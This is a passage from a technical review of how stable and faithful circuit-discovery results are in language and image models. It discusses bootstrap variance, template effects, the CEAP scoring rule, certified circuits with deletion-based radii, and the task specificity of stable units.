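| Greater-Than (continuing a range of years) | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) |

The average index for paraphrasing was 0.799, which does not include subject-verb agreement. Leaving that task out of all three averages gives 0.43 for bootstrap samples, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases.

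Bootstrap samples gave the least stable circuits, which is odd because an edge's average score should vary about as much between bootstrap samples as between fresh datasets of the same size. The error of the Llama circuits for IOI also fell from 0.66 to 0.15 with new prompts, so the two conditions probably differed in something else, such as the number of prompts. This makes 0.561 a poor guide to how stable circuits are in general.

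Stability and faithfulness are only loosely related in these results. On IOI, the more stable Llama circuits were also more faithful. But with new prompts for subject-verb agreement, the Llama circuits had a stability index of 0.80 and still disagreed with the model on 77% of prompts, a failure that checking stability alone would have missed.

Circuits were less stable in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models, but the models also come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

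Part of the instability arises because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With the attribution approximation, it often exceeded the mean. An average over 100 prompts would then have a standard error of about 5% of the mean for exact patching and often more than 10% for the approximation. This matters little for edges that score far above the cutoff, but edges near it will keep entering and leaving the circuit when the prompts are resampled.

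Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have a mean index above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, to be called stable. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task met this threshold.

### Choices made by the researcher

The settings used to find a circuit can affect the result as much as the prompts do. In one experiment, the same team varied the resampling, scoring, averaging and patching methods together and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Only 464 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. In the team's list of the most frequent edges, only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

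*CIRCUS* (2026) proposes sorting edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear across a range of settings. The frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes, so they don't estimate the probability that an edge is real. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that circuits in GPT-2 small change with the settings, but less than random circuits of the same size would (instability of 0.27 against 0.42).

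### Mixed templates and noisy scores

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), a reply to the variance study, argues that a single task may not have a single circuit. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from different templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [noun] that the [nouns] [verb]". The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

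Pooling prompts from different templates can make real causes look unstable. Suppose edge A has an effect of 1 on prompts from one template and none on prompts from another, edge B has the reverse pattern, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, each edge has an average effect of 0.5. In each resample, the method selects the edge that affects the more common template, so each edge has a selection frequency of about one half. Searching for a circuit within each template avoids this problem.

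Templates can't explain all of the instability, though. Greater-Than prompts differ in little more than a noun and a year, but the Llama circuits for that task were among the least stable.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) gives another example of circuits that differ for a good reason. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand and ranked the edges of Gemma-2-2B by their effect on each type. The rankings formed about five families, which separated problems with the longer number first from those with the longer number second. Swapping the numbers could change the model's accuracy by more than 20%. The model seems to add differently depending on the order, and a method that returned one stable circuit for all addition would hide this.

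To reduce the remaining noise, Wu and colleagues changed how edges are scored. Both the old and new methods move the input in $K$ small steps from one prompt of a pair to the other. Let $a^k$ be an edge's activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ the gradient of the behaviour score with respect to it. The two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

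EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, while CEAP, the new method, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step.

The difference matters when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose one edge's activation $a$ rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays there, and it contributes $2a - a^2$ to the score. A second edge's activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 and contributes $0.8a$. Patching the first edge changes the score by 1, and patching the second by 0.8. CEAP gives exactly these values, but EAP-IG gives the first edge only 0.5, because it also averages over the second half of the path, where the activation is constant and the gradient is zero. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the score is a sum of separate contributions like these, and that EAP-IG doesn't always do so.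 The proof doesn't cover edges that interact.

The stability test compared CEAP with EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, which gave six pairs of circuits to compare. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's average Jaccard index was higher than EAP-IG's or about equal to it, and its circuits were about as faithful. The improvement is modest, and circuits still differ between templates. In one case, a patch meant to encourage plural verbs used a circuit found on another prompt and made the model favour singular verbs.

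The same paper explains why faithfulness scores for single prompts can look alarming. A common measure divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect and takes the ratio's distance from 1. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the measure is 20, although the two effects differ by only 0.2. A small model effect doesn't inflate circuit error in this way.

### Keeping only what survives deletion

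Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use resampling to build the circuit, and their method is the closest in this field to stability selection. It works with any discovery algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a set of components (neurons or edges). The steps are as follows.

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p_{del}$.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
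3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the votes for each component.
4. Keep a component if its selection probability is above a threshold $\tau$, reject it if the probability is below $1 - \tau$, and otherwise abstain.

The vote counts only estimate the selection probabilities, so the fourth step uses a statistical test, corrected for the number of components to give 99.9% confidence in the whole set of decisions. The final circuit contains only the components that were kept. Since abstaining and rejecting both leave a component out, the rule is the same as in stability selection, apart from the test and the size of the subsamples.

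The guarantee is different. Stability selection bounds the expected number of false selections under the assumptions discussed earlier. Anani and colleagues instead bound how much a component's selection probability can change if someone edits the dataset by adding, removing or replacing up to $r$ examples. With probability $p_{del}^r$, the random deletions remove every example affected by the edits, and what remains has the same distribution for both datasets. If $p$ is the selection probability on the original dataset and $p'$ is the probability on the edited one, then

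$$p' \ge p - (1 - p_{del}^{\,r})$$

A component with $p$ above $\tau$ therefore keeps its majority as long as $\tau - 1 + p_{del}^r$ is at least one half. The largest whole number of edits that satisfies this is the certified radius

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{del}} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{del} = 0.9$, the ratio is $\log 0.55 / \log 0.9 \approx 5.67$, so the radius is 5. After five edits, the selection probability is at least $0.95 - (1 - 0.59) = 0.54$. After six, it could be as low as 0.48, which would lose the component its majority.

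Anani and colleagues state a stronger theorem, in which the certified circuit stays the same after up to $r$ edits, but their proof shows only that the majority doesn't change. A component whose selection probability falls from 0.95 to 0.54 still has a majority, but the method would now abstain and leave it out. Even one edit can cause this under their default settings for images, $p_{del} = 0.6$, $\tau = 0.95$ and a radius of 1. Suppose the algorithm selects a neuron whenever at least one of six particular photos survives deletion. The neuron's selection probability is $1 - 0.6^6 \approx 0.953$, so the method keeps it. Removing one of the six photos lowers the probability to $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.922$, and the neuron drops out of the circuit.

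### Gains in size and accuracy

The tests compared certified circuits with ordinary ones from the same discovery algorithm. For each, the table gives the highest accuracy at any circuit size and, in brackets, the share of components kept. ResNet-101 is an image classifier.

| Test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, ResNet-101 | 0.78 | 0.83 (70%) | 0.95 (34%) |
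| Photos chosen to fool classifiers, ResNet-101 | 0.07 | 0.60 (40%) | 0.94 (34%) |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 (30%) | 1.00 (13%) |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 (4%) | 1.00 (1%) |
| Harder IOI with distracting text, GPT-2 small | 0.79 | 0.85 (30%) | 0.91 (30%) |

The image accuracies are less impressive than they look, because the test used each class's circuit only on photos of that class. A circuit that labelled every photo "digital watch" would score 100% on watches. This could well be part of why a circuit reached 94% on photos where the full model reached 7%. On a vision transformer, a different type of image model, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

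In the language tests, the main benefit of the certified circuits was their smaller size. The researchers chose the best $\tau$ and $p_{del}$ for each task and test set after seeing the results, which probably makes the certified circuits look somewhat better than they are.

On these image tests, keeping every neuron selected in more than half of the 1,000 runs worked better than a single run on all the data, and the stricter threshold worked better still. So both resampling and the high threshold contributed to the improvement. The pathway studies in genetics included no such comparison.

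Repeating the procedure with 40 random seeds gave nearly identical circuits, with an average Jaccard index of 0.973 over 100 image classes. This index isn't comparable with the 0.561 for bootstrap samples, because all 40 repetitions used the same photos and only the random deletions changed. With 1,000 runs per circuit, a selection frequency near 0.95 has a standard error of 0.007, so the circuits should agree closely.

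The procedure also takes little compute when the algorithm averages a score over examples. The researchers computed each photo's scores once and reused them in every subsample, so 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single run. A group lasso would need refitting for every subsample.

For radii of 42 to 59 edits, the researchers set $p_{del}$ to 0.99. With 1,000 photos per image class, about ten photos remain in each run, and circuits with a radius of 59 still did better than ordinary ones on all five image datasets. The language tests had only 100 prompts, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in 37% of runs. A component selected only in non-empty samples would have a selection probability of at most 0.63, well below the thresholds of 0.85 to 0.95, so the radii in the language tests depend on how the software treats empty samples. With so few prompts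 per run, the vote mostly measures how many individual prompts have the component in their circuit, rather than how stable an average over many prompts is.

### Causes left out and proxies certified

The certificate guarantees that the majority vote on a component stays the same under small edits to the dataset. It doesn't show whether the component causes the behaviour, and both false positives and false negatives are possible.

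Suppose two attention heads do the same job, their scores are equal on average, and the discovery algorithm has room for only one of them. Each gets about 500 of the 1,000 votes, a selection probability near 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.95 the method abstains on both. If the behaviour needs at least one of the heads, the certified circuit won't reproduce it, even though every run found a head that would have worked. Counting votes for the pair would solve this vote splitting. The list of abstentions at least shows where to look for such pairs.

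Members of real circuits can replace one another without much change in their joint effect. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used two different samples of examples to search for circuits of SAE latents related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The edges found with the two samples had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, but the directions obtained by averaging over each circuit's latents had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and steering Gemma-2-2B with them reduced sycophancy by nearly the same amount. Two samples are very few, but the result suggests that a finding can change less than a low Jaccard index would imply.

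Suppose that a dataset contains 50 photos of digital watches, all on a wrist. One neuron responds to wrists, and the later layers don't use it to recognise watches. If the discovery algorithm ranks neurons by activation, one of the three scoring rules that Anani and colleagues tested on images, it selects the wrist neuron in practically every run. The method certifies the neuron, although ablating it would not affect the answer. A radius of 5 doesn't prevent this, because at least 45 of the original wrist photos remain after five edits.

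In the actual experiment, the method abstained on neurons for hands and wrists and kept neurons for watch faces. Presumably only some of the photos showed a wrist. Deleting examples can expose a proxy only if some of the examples lack it.

A discovery algorithm based on interventions protects better against selecting inert neurons, because patching one has no effect in any subsample. But the algorithm's errors then carry over to the certificate. EAP-IG would give the edge in the earlier example a score of 0.5 instead of 1 on every prompt, and resampling would make that wrong score look reliable.

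### Whether stable units matter only for their own task

A unit can be stable and causal without being specific to the behaviour, if the model needs it for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored all units by attribution and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The units in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. They measured reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They also measured a specificity gap, defined as how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's.

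Circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons had a median reuse of 88.6% with EAP-IG, but an average specificity gap of only 0.7 percentage points, so ablating the circuit for addition, for instance, would tell a researcher little about addition. Much of the stability in the Gemma 2 models arises because the top 10% of components is about 24 units, and nearly all of them are among the model's 26 neuron blocks. Circuits of single neurons had a median reuse of only 3.9% but a specificity gap of 29.4 points.

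Li and Subramani repeated the study with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B. The figures for all three kinds of unit are averages over the six tasks, and the gap is a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

| Unit | Reuse | Specificity gap | Units in an average task circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | at least 91% on every task | −0.2% | tens |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

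Latents were about as specific as neurons, with a tenth as many units per circuit, but they were not exclusive to their tasks. On addition and the three multiple-choice tasks, ablating a task's own latents removed 55 to 100% of its accuracy, while ablating another task's latents removed 26 to 31%. Researchers who ablate selected latents therefore need to test other behaviours too, or they may mistake general damage for a specific effect.

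IOI provides a real case of latents that are stable but apparently unimportant. At least half of the prompts shared 256 latents, and the model still answered every prompt correctly without them. Ablating each prompt's own top latents instead reduced the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that pick the name differ from prompt to prompt. The shared latents may still have affected the score without changing the answer, which accuracy would not detect. But ranking latents by how many prompts they appear in would have put the shared latents ahead of the ones that pick the name.

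A ranking based on larger samples can be stable even when reuse across prompts is low. Suppose a latent has a large effect on a fifth of the prompts and none on the rest. It appears in only 20% of the single-prompt circuits, so it fails any threshold above that. But its average effect barely changes between random halves of 1,000 prompts, so a method that averages before selecting could include it every time. This favours large subsamples for latents, since a latent often covers only a small part of a concept.

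The attribution method also affects which units look stable. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which modifies how gradients pass through the model. For circuits of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.
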